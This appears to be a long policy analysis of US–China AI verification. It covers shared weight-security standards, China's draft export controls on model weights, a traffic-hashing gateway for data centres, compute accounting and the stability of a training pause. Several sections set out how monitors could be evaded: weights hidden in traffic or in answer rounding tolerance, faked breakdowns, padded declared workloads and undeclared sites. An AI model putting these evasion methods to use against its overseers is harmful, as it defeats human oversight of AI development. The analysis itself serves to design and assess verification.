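A standard that protects China's commercial models would also protect its military ones. American and Chinese intelligence services would both find it harder to steal the other country's weights and learn what its models can do. In their 1972 arms treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's spy satellites, because each used its own satellites to check that the other was keeping its word. Better weight security would instead reduce what each side could see, which could make it more afraid of what the other was hiding.

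But China doesn't need a joint project to improve its security. Anyone can read the SL5 standard, and Chinese engineers can build most of what it requires. An agreement to use the same published text would therefore make American spying little harder than publication already has. The objection is much stronger against practical help, such as designing hardware together or testing each other's defences. The United States also has more to lose from theft as long as its models are ahead, so it may benefit overall if both countries' models become harder to steal, though an agency whose main job is spying on China might disagree.

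Others would worry that a shared method shows attackers where to look. Bucknall and colleagues accept this, and would share only high-level protocols. Cryptographers generally want a method to be secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The data limit meets this standard, but guard schedules and alarm thresholds don't. Sharing a design also means that a single flaw would expose both countries, and a government that found one could quietly fix its own systems and use the flaw against the other. Requiring equipment from two different suppliers, as the SL5 standard does for encryption between buildings, reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

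In its 2025 commentary, RAND prefers non-technical subjects for talks with China, partly because safety technology might help Chinese organisations develop AI faster and more dangerously, as "seatbelts and brakes" can for drivers. China might then become a stronger competitor, give military tasks to slightly safer but still unreliable systems, or cause accidents that spread beyond its borders.

This argument is weaker for weight security than for most safety research. Securing a model's weights does not make the model more reliable, so it gives a general no extra reason to trust it. But it may remove a reason not to deploy the model. A navy might hesitate to put its best model on a ship that an enemy could capture, and a sealed module would make it hesitate less. *AI Security Priorities* lists use in highly sensitive national security settings as one of the module's advantages, though such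 use is close to what RAND fears.

RAND's advice would limit the proposal to procedural matters, such as which models deserve protection, what the security levels mean and how developers should report a theft. RAND concedes that even these could have some of the seatbelt effect. It adds that the United States could also learn from China, whose three AI regulations at the time all required some form of incident reporting. Two RAND researchers, Patricia Paskov and Casey Mahoney, helped write the proposal for shared weight standards, so RAND's researchers may not all favor such a narrow version.

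### What if anyone can download the model?

Many of China's best-known models are open-weight, and securing weights that anyone can download is pointless. China has also gained influence abroad from openness. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, turned out to be built on DeepSeek's V3, and that Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Alibaba's Qwen. The Chinese government might therefore see little point in a standard for keeping weights secret.

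China's position has become less clear since the summer. In a July speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Some commentators took the call for open source as a final decision. But Chinese officials often demand development and security together, and Webster concluded in August that they had not yet decided how to balance the two.

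In October the Ministry of Commerce, known as MOFCOM, and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft of new export controls. It would add 40 technologies to China's list of exports that need a licence or are forbidden, and MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) counts 23 of them in AI. A developer would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

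- its training took at least 10^26 calculations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten in certain respects.

The figure of 10^26 also appears in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in California's 2025 law on large developers. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached it by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth as much computing. Four models had passed two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. The top-ten condition is much vaguer, because the draft does not name a ranking, and a high place in a single category, such as usage, might be enough.

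The draft controls exempt technology that is already public. A developer that wants to publish a restricted model would get a licence more or less automatically, according to the ministry's answers to reporters, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Foreigners could keep using restricted models over the internet without a licence. Installing one on computers abroad would require a licence, though the procedure would be easier if the developer used its own cloud there. The draft therefore seems to make it easier to publish a model's weights than to install them on a foreign customer's servers.

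The outright bans listed in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) include tools for attacking critical infrastructure, and models trained on what China classes as "core data" and offered as a service. AI that helps people find software flaws would need a licence. The ministry justified the ban on attack tools partly by the danger that "non-state actors" could get hold of them, which is the concern the two governments would find easiest to share.

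Exporters have had to register with the ministry since 16 October, before any of the new controls take effect. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week and then completed open releases and licensing deals abroad, according to a state-media account reported in etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). The public comment period closed on 15 November, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal on 3 December. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it could stop open releases, though it is not doing so now.

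Chinese developers have already become more careful. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent removed some hacking abilities from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, but only after security reviews and after warning organisations about flaws in their systems.

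The leading American developers mostly keep the weights of their strongest models private, although OpenAI has published some smaller ones. They have also begun to restrict access to their most capable hacking models. Anthropic has offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive work, and has worked with the US government to let a chosen group test the hacking abilities of its most advanced systems. In November 2026, a month after China proposed export licences for weights, the US Commerce Department removed its own unenforced export category for them. Much of the recent argument in Washington has been about whether to ban or restrict Chinese models.

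The claim that China has little to guard is therefore weaker than it was a year ago, and it was never completely true. A developer that publishes a model's weights can still keep the training data and code secret, and every open model is secret until its release. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities before deciding whether to publish it needs to prevent theft during the tests, or it could lose control of that decision. But China still has less interest in a standard than America does, and Beijing could reasonably ask for something in return.

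Openly published models pose a more basic problem for the proposal. If one country secures a model that can attack hospitals and the other publishes one that is nearly as capable, criminals will download the second, and securing the first will have achieved very little. Common security standards would protect the public from the most dangerous models only if both governments also stopped their developers from publishing them. China's draft places no such limit on developers and makes licences for open releases nearly automatic.

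## A proposal for jointly trusted monitoring equipment in data centres

Even under a shared security standard, neither government would know what the other's data centres were being used for. A developer could guard its model weights perfectly and still use them for something its government had promised to forbid. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitoring device designed for rivals to use without trusting each other's processors. It would record everything passing between a cluster of AI chips and the outside world, in a form that reveals nothing until inspectors ask to check part of it.

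The device, called a Secure Gateway Device, would provide evidence of whether the operator (the company or government that runs the cluster) did the work it claims to have done. A treaty or law, rather than the device, would have to define which work is allowed.

### From the cable to the check

Internet traffic normally reaches a data centre in encrypted form, and a computer near the entrance decrypts it. The gateway would sit just behind that computer, where every message to or from the AI chips has to pass. A large data centre would probably need many gateways working in parallel. The procedure is as follows:

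1. Before any traffic arrives, the operator and the inspectors generate random numbers together. Each side commits to a number in sealed form, then both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them digit by digit. If the operator chose 0110 and the inspectors chose 1010, the result is 1100, with a 1 wherever the two differ. Neither side can steer the result, because each chose before seeing the other's number.
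2. As each packet of data passes through, the gateway overwrites the parts of its header that a computer can normally fill in as it likes.
3. The gateway holds packets for a moment and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message, as in Morse code.
4. It calculates a hash of the contents of each group of packets. A hash is a short fingerprint, here 32 bytes long. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.
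5. It sends the hashes, and nothing else, to the inspectors along a separate optical fibre.
6. The operator stores the full text of the traffic, and notes which questions and answers went into which hash.
7. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes. The operator sends the matching questions and answers to a secure checking facility, where computers run the model again. If the result gives the same hash, the operator's record is genuine.

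Overwriting the headers matters because even trivial choices can carry a message. A customer's computer picks a port number for each connection, and choosing between 5000 and 5001 can send one bit. At 1,000 connections a second, that is about 10 megabytes a day. The replacement values have to be random, since an attacker who could predict them could hijack connections. Both sides have to help generate them, since a side that chose them alone could use them to send messages.

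The two sides monitor each other's equipment with optical splitters, pieces of glass without electronics that divide the light in a fibre into two copies. The inspectors supply the processor that calculates the hashes. The operator receives a copy of everything the processor sends, recalculates the hashes and confirms that nothing else is on the fibre. The operator also runs a small device that evens out the timing of the hashes, in case the inspectors' processor is sending signals through the gaps between them. The inspectors have their own splitter behind that device, so they would notice if it changed anything.

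This avoids a problem that engineers may be unable to solve. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey which found that no single technique can convincingly rule out tampering by a very capable adversary during a chip's design or manufacture. Nobody can patch such a flaw after the chip is made.

### What exists so far

The gateway exists only as a design and a simulation. The simulation, written in Python, handled about 39 megabits (5 megabytes) a second. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, a cluster of 100,000 chips sends out 40 gigabytes a second, about 8,000 times as much.

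The gap is smaller than it looks, because Python is slow and engineers have already built most of the parts for other purposes. Devices that scrub network traffic run at 100 gigabits a second, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of recording taps to monitor trades. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that about an eighth of a reprogrammable chip costing roughly $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second. In the worst case, storing a year of traffic would take about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

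They expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. It could consist of one AI server, one gateway and one checking server. After that, they want security specialists to test the whole scheme by attacking it.

### How a forbidden model could still get out

If a fraction f of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. If one record in a thousand is false, inspectors who make 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is.

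A smuggler may need far fewer false records than that. In the worst case above, the cluster sends out about 3.5 million gigabytes a day, so an operator that had secretly trained a model could hide its one terabyte of weights in less than 0.03 per cent of a day's traffic. If all records are the same size, 3,200 checks on that day's records would catch this about 60 per cent of the time, and 10,000 checks about 94 per cent. The same 3,200 checks spread over a year would almost certainly miss it. The scheme therefore depends on frequent checks, which are possible under the design, although it does not specify how often they must happen.

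The operator could also hide data in genuine answers. When computers run a model again, tiny rounding differences between chips can change which word comes next, so the inspectors have to tolerate small deviations. The operator can exploit that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this gives

0.1 × 200,000 × 2,000 = 40 million bits a second

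or 5 megabytes a second, enough to send out a terabyte in 2.3 days. That assumes the chips work at full capacity and the operator controls every answer. Without the checks, the operator could hide roughly 200 times as much.

Researchers are working on making models reproduce their answers exactly, which would close most of this gap. DeepSeek published software for this in April 2026 and claims it slows the model very little. So a Chinese developer has already helped with a problem that American inspectors would need to solve.

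The estimate of 0.1 bits comes from research on detecting thieves who hide stolen weights in a model's answers. The same checks would protect the operator from such theft, so a developer has a reason to want a gateway even if it has no interest in proving anything to a rival.

Faked breakdowns would leak much less. A cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 genuine hardware failures a day, and an operator that chose when each answer broke off could send out about 1,000 bits a day, or a sentence or two. But a short message might be enough if the forbidden model ran entirely inside the cluster. The gateway checks only what leaves the cluster, and Cankaya and colleagues plan further taps between the machines inside.

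They also assume that data has no other way out of the building. But radio signals, power lines and even heat can carry data out, and under the draft SL5 standard, staff take large files out of the weight enclaves on encrypted disks. Inspectors would have to record those disks too.

### Six layers of verification

To show that a state is keeping an AI agreement, inspectors must establish that its declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of verification for this, drawing partly on 18 interviews with experts.

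| Layer | How it works | Gap it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the AI chip | The chip runs only approved system software and signs a record of each job | Shows work inside the chip that outside equipment can only infer |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between machines | Needs no trust in the AI chip or its maker |
| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power, temperature or electromagnetic signals, and trusted computers rerun samples of declared work | Can reveal chips doing work that leaves no trace on a tapped cable |
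| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations in confidence | Can expose hidden sites and tampering with the monitors |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors question employees on agreed subjects | Can expose contradictions among people who would never come forward |
| National intelligence | States use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Needs no cooperation from the other state |

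Any one layer, fully developed, could in principle be enough on its own, and using several would provide backup if one failed. The gateway is a network tap, but it sits further out than the taps Baker and colleagues describe, which would record data moving between chips or servers and so capture more of the work. But a single server can exchange about 100 gigabytes a second with its neighbours, more than twice what the gateways would have to handle for an entire cluster of 100,000 chips.

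The layers that rely on people are the simplest, and many people would know about a large violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. To protect whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues would have the operator regularly send many employees to an office that the inspectors control, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. The American and Chinese governments would find this hard to accept. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret project to American inspectors would look like a spy to the Chinese authorities, whatever the agreement said. A state could also restrict the project to a small, loyal group, which will become easier as AI takes over more of the engineering.

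National intelligence already works without permission, though it would see less as both countries protected their model weights better.

### Hardware that can refuse a job

James Petrie, Onni Aarne and others have made a related proposal, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs). Baker and colleagues describe FlexHEGs as devices that would sit next to AI chips and examine the chips' data and instructions. Earlier versions put the whole server in a tamper-proof case and blocked any job that broke the rules.

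The gateway only collects evidence, so inspectors might learn of a violation weeks after it happened. A FlexHEG could stop a forbidden training run before it started, even in an undeclared data centre. But the device itself has to determine whether a job is allowed, so, unlike the gateway, it needs a processor that both sides trust. The strongest versions would also require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chip, and nobody has shown that a case can withstand tampering by a determined state.

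The ability to refuse jobs also gives whoever controls it power over the computers. Beijing already suspects that chip location checks could lead to an American off switch, and a FlexHEG would contain an off switch by design. Its supporters suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of the switch. Baker and colleagues mention a milder arrangement for a related proposal, in which chips need regular licences to keep running. The operator would issue its own licences from a small set of known machines, and inspectors would see each licence but couldn't veto it. China might accept that more easily, though an attack on those few machines could still shut down its chips. To reduce that risk, it could keep spare machines in secure locations.

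### Accounting for every chip

The gateway's records of traffic give little idea of how hard the chips are working. Inspectors could find out by compute accounting, in which they estimate all the calculation that a cluster has done and subtract the part that the operator can explain. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

- Count the hours for which the chips were running, and work out whether an efficient operator would have needed that many for the declared work.
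- Measure the power that the chips use, and convert it into a number of operations.
- Compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a version of the third approach on real hardware. It uses recordings of the electric current that an Nvidia H200 draws while training, answering users and running tasks unrelated to AI. Some recordings contain bursts of training hidden in work that the operator has declared as answering users. This is the right kind of test because it includes an attempt to cheat. Monitoring a data centre would be harder, since inspectors would face thousands of chips and an operator with time to disguise the pattern of current.

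Take a cluster of 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, about as many as an Nvidia H100, and suppose they achieve 40 per cent of that speed on average. In a day they perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 operations

If the operator cannot explain 5 per cent of this, it may be hiding up to 1.7 × 10^23 operations a day. A secret training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in China's draft export controls, would then take about 580 days. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

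| Case | Days to hide 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 100,000 chips, 5 per cent unexplained | 580 |
| 100,000 chips, 1 per cent unexplained | 2,900 |
| 1 million chips, 5 per cent unexplained | 58 |
| 100,000 chips that the operator says run at 40 per cent of full speed but which really reach 50 per cent | 116 |

The last case is the most worrying because nothing would appear to be missing. The operator would finish the declared work in four-fifths of the time it claimed and use the rest for the secret run. To detect this, inspectors would have to know how efficient the operator's software could be, which is hard to judge from outside. Baker and colleagues report that chips can run at under 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of their theoretical speed, depending on the task. The weather also affects speed, which varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day when Meta trained its Llama 3 model.

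An operator could also inflate its declarations by claiming to have run the same job twice, or by submitting a program with many pointless steps that it never carried out. Inspectors can search for duplicates and rerun samples of the work, but Baker and colleagues consider padded programs particularly hard to detect.

Compute accounting would therefore suit a high limit much better than a low one. A secret run that took 580 days would probably produce an outdated model. Under a limit of 10^24 operations, the strictest among the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, the same 5 per cent would be enough to break the limit in six days.

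Even honest operators would have some unexplained compute, so the two sides would need to agree on how to respond to it. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with questions, then closer inspection and, if necessary, a temporary shutdown. A stricter draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not adequately verify.

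### Spying and sabotage through the monitor

The trade-off between transparency and security is worst at the end of the gateway procedure, because the checking facility can't run a model again without its weights. The operator would have to put those weights, its most valuable file, in a facility that serves its rival's inspectors.

Baker and colleagues would divide control of such a facility. The inspectors would supply and guard the computers, so that they could trust the results. The operator would guard the room around them, block radio signals, search people as they left and let out only the agreed verdict, as with the information barriers for plutonium. They admit that a guard might take a bribe, but argue that operators already accept this risk in their own data centres. That comparison understates the risk, because an operator does not normally let a rival supply the computers that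 hold its weights. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that inspectors could rerun the work on the same kind of hardware as the operator's, and use network taps so that they need not trust that hardware. The operator might then supply the computers itself, which would reduce the danger.

The gateway could also leak secrets before any check takes place, because customers' questions and answers would normally pass through it in readable form. If the data centre encrypts traffic all the way to the chips, the gateway can record the encrypted version instead, and the operator can keep the keys until a check. If each hash covered a single token, a spy could hash all 200,000 or so tokens that a model uses and look up each token of an answer by its hash. Sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing 100 packets together, would prevent this. The number of hashes might still show a rival how busy the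 data centre was.

Baker and colleagues want both sides to use the same simple, published design, perhaps one they develop together. This makes it harder to hide a weakness in the plans. The gateway's shared random numbers, for example, remain unpredictable as long as either side's contribution is, so neither government has to rely on the other's generator. However, the device that arrives may differ from the published design. Publication also helps a dishonest operator look for gaps, so Baker and colleagues would keep some tests secret. But an operator would then have to let its rival run unknown software on its model and rely on strict limits on what came out.

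To check that the equipment matches the plans, each side could pick units at random and take them apart. Suppose the inspectors deliver 100 gateways and the operator dismantles ten. If ten of the 100 contain a bug, the operator has a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one does, the chance is 10 per cent. Random selection therefore works much better against an operator who has to tamper with many power meters to hide a training run than against a spy who needs only one working bug. The splitters offer better protection against the spy, because the operator can see everything that leaves on the inspectors' fibre. A bug would have to send its data out another way, such as by radio.

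A state might also ask for records to be destroyed after a set time. The inspectors hold only hashes, which are of little use to a thief once the original text is gone. The operator holds the text, which could include a year of customers' conversations, so early deletion would also protect those customers. But after deletion the inspectors could no longer check a period that later came under suspicion. Baker and colleagues see an advantage in storing some material securely for years, since the possibility that future methods could expose cheating might deter an operator. Another problem with deletion is that neither side can prove it has destroyed every copy of a digital file. The best compromise would probably be to keep records of ordinary traffic for a short period, and to extend that period whenever the inspectors raised a question.

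The last danger is that monitoring would show an attacker where a data centre is and how it is laid out. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, and that commercial satellites can already see large data centres. That answers the concern about location, but inspectors would also learn where the cables run and where the gateways are. Since all traffic passes through the gateways, disabling them would cut off the data centre. The operator could install spares and keep inspectors away from the power supply and cooling as far as possible, but it could not hide where the taps are.

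### Sites that nobody declares

Monitoring equipment works only where it is installed, so an operator could obey every rule in its declared data centres and still train a forbidden model somewhere else.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s or equivalent chips, as long as nobody tries to hide them. Such a site uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building its size. In a test, one researcher's software for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of cooling found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container.

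Koopmanschap and Barten think an owner trying to hide a site might be able to conceal even 100,000 chips, though it would be difficult. At the speeds assumed above, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would complete 10^26 operations in about 290 days, half the time needed by the unexplained 5 per cent of a declared 100,000-chip cluster. A hidden site with 100,000 chips would need only a month. Beyond a certain point, more precise monitoring of declared sites achieves little unless the two governments also get better at finding hidden ones. Baker and colleagues would track chips from the factory onwards and rely on whistleblowers and intelligence for the rest, but tracking new chips does not find those that people have already bought.

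### How soon it could be ready

The people-based layers could start with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programmes ready to implement, but they are unsure how well any of these layers would work against a determined state. They expect that cheats could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

Security features on the chips may take longest, because existing chips may have flaws that can't be fixed and so need replacing. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors can be added to existing chips, but precise accounting might require one for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. Few people were working on these problems when Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025. They mention $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024.

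They recommend running pilot projects first, then having the best available specialists, possibly including intelligence agencies, attack the equipment before it is mass-produced. Cankaya and colleagues' estimate of a few months covers only a demonstration of the gateway. The United States and China could run that demonstration before agreeing on any limits. It could use a single server and an open-weight model, so neither side would have to put secret weights in the checking facility.

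## Agreements to limit AI training, and deterrence by sabotage

A binding limit on AI training would require two governments to agree on a rule, such as a cap on the compute a developer may use to train a model, and on what happens when someone breaks it. A demonstration of monitoring equipment would not create that obligation. One proposal puts the rule and the consequences of breaking it into a treaty. Another has no treaty and relies on each side's ability to sabotage the other's AI projects.

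### A draft treaty

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns against building AI much smarter than humans, proposed a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards such AI, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing models. The researchers concede that neither government is worried enough to sign it.

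The draft limits training by the number of calculations a developer performs:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer hands over its code and data for review; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10^23 | Forbidden |

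These limits are strict enough to forbid anyone from training another model like DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations. China's draft export controls start at 10^26 operations.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, so a small unmonitored cluster could not easily break the main limit.

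A cap on compute weakens as methods improve. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, a run of 10^24 operations could achieve what had taken about 8 × 10^25. MIRI's researchers would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, makes AI chips more efficient, or helps developers train models across scattered sites. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. MIRI's researchers think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers.

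The United States and China would each have a veto on the council that runs the coalition. The council could order an inspection of a suspected site with 24 hours' notice, but only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. To make up for this, the two countries would run their own intelligence efforts, and all parties would promise not to interfere with each other's "national technical means", which the draft defines to include cyber capabilities as well as satellites. That promise is hard to reconcile with good security, because a developer that isolates its network from foreign hackers also blocks those who are checking for violations.

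If sanctions failed to stop a violation, a country could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice, and surrender or destroy its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

The draft agreement has no article on stealing model weights. Inspectors may not take storage devices out of a training facility, and no country gains access to another's models without the owner's consent. But the coalition's technical body may ask for copies of any model it monitors, including the finished version, so it could end up holding weights from many countries. An appendix recommends better security for AI projects, and its examples of whom to keep out are terrorists and rogue states.

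### Why a pause makes theft more attractive

While developers are racing, a stolen model goes out of date within months, but during a pause it stays at the frontier until the pause ends. A pause therefore makes slow theft worthwhile. A thief who had to spread the copying over three years to avoid notice would still end up with a model as good as any in the world if the pause lasted that long.

Theft would also bypass the limit on training, because copying a file takes no training compute. Suppose both countries stop when the American models are six months ahead, and China then copies the best of them. Neither country has exceeded the cap, but the United States has lost the lead that made stopping feel safe. If China then secretly trains the copy further, it starts from the frontier. A one-terabyte model would just fit into the memory of 16 H100s, so a thief could run it on hardware that the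 draft does not monitor, though only for a few users at a time.

The parties could declare theft a breach of the treaty, but the draft accepts hacking as a way of checking compliance. An intruder who can see what model a data centre is training may also be able to copy it, and the victim would have no good way of telling whether an intrusion was for inspection or theft.

### Why rivals so rarely agree to limits

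The conflict between checking compliance and protecting the inspected state is much older than AI. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) points out that two states that build weapons against each other often end up with the same balance of power they could have negotiated without paying for the weapons. Yet states agree to limits much less often than this would suggest. The paper attributes this to monitoring, which must reveal enough to catch cheating but not so much that the inspected state becomes easier to attack.

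In simplified form, a deal needs a level of access t for which

t_detect ≤ t ≤ t_safe

where t_detect is the least access that would reveal cheating in time, and t_safe is the most that the inspected state can allow without endangering itself. If t_detect is higher than t_safe, no level of inspection will do, even if both states would honestly prefer a limit. An online appendix by Coe and Vaynman shows that the main results still hold when both sides can arm.

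They find the problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the arms races between the world wars, and the Cold War. Inspectors looking for hidden weapons in Iraq wanted to enter sites run by the security services that protected Saddam Hussein, and what they learned there could also have helped someone trying to kill him. The first American–Soviet treaty on long-range missiles avoided the problem by limiting launchers, which satellites could count.

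Limits on AI training look hard to verify safely. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are serving customers or training a forbidden model, so t_detect is high. t_safe is low because an inspector inside the building might learn how to steal the weights and sabotage the machines.

Joint safeguarding could raise t_safe, because well-protected weights would make an inspector's knowledge less dangerous. It could also lower t_detect, because an information barrier or a gateway that passes on only hashes would let inspectors detect cheating while seeing less. But these measures would not make rivals want an agreement. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) points out that research on arms control concentrates on technical problems like these, and first asks why adversaries negotiate at all.

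### How long a pause could last

A pause may become harder to maintain over time, even if both sides want it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. They agree to stop making their AI models more capable but continue safety research. Either can cheat by secretly resuming capability work.

A follower that cheats makes progress in two ways:

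progress per month = own research + δ × gap

The second term is diffusion, meaning everything the follower learns from the leader. It closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. As the follower catches up there is less left to learn, so it slows down. If both its own research and δ stay constant, then

catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the start. With u = 3.9, diffusion provides about four-fifths of the follower's progress and the ratio is 2, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan didn't measure diffusion. He took the six and 12 months from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and worked backwards. In his full model, where research speeds up over time, δ comes out at 10.6 per cent a month and diffusion at 81 per cent of initial progress.

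Gan then gives each outcome a value for each country:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so they race and get 1.0 each. Monitoring changes this as follows:

1. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and the cheat gets only the value of a race, 1.0. If they don't, it gets 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of escaping detection falls to (2.5 − 1.0) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or 68 per cent.
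2. If inspectors would find a violation at an average rate of m per month, and the other country has w months in which to respond, the chance of escaping is e^(−mw). Keeping it at 68 per cent or less requires m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w.
3. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m. The agreement is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither will pay for more than m = 0.0556.
4. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

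The response time w is the time the follower needs to catch up, and it shrinks during the pause. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months because companies continue to install chips to serve customers. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more compute and finishes sooner, even though the capability gap has not changed.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring (each country will pay at most 1.5) |
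|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the agreement is worth.

### How much weight the figure can bear

The 18.9 months are an illustration rather than a forecast. Gan chose the values and the monitoring cost himself, and acknowledges that no evidence guides the most important ones, the worth a country places on survival and on strategic control. He also assumes that the follower would have 12 months in which to respond to a secret advance by the leader, however long the pause had lasted. Changing one assumption at a time moves the date a long way:

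| Change | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower's time to respond shrinks too | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader, but is still six months behind | Never starts |

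The result also depends on what counts as losing. Gan treats the moment when the follower overtakes the halted leader as decisive, but in his simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first. The date of overtaking therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to attack.

The game also assumes lower risks than the scenario it is based on, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. Under the scenario's risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart such a dangerous race, and the follower, knowing this, could cheat freely. Cooperation works only between month 6.1 and month 10.4, after safety research has made the leader's threat to restart the race believable.

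Governments might also find the standard of detection hard to accept. At the cheapest level of monitoring that deters cheating, an attempt to cheat would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that rate to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it.

The direction of the effect is more believable than the date, because a secret project gets faster if compute keeps growing during a pause, whatever values the two governments put on the outcomes. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal of July 2026, would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, which is much longer than any period in the table. Slowing the growth of compute would address the cause, so the draft agreement would let its council cap the number of AI chips made each year.

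### What better security would change

Better security would reduce diffusion (δ). Gan calculates that halving it lengthens the catch-up time at the start of a pause from 12 months to 14.9. Solving his equation with half the diffusion and everything else unchanged moves the last workable month from 18.9 to about 22.7, and removing diffusion entirely moves it to about 26.3. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause more than even perfect secrecy would.

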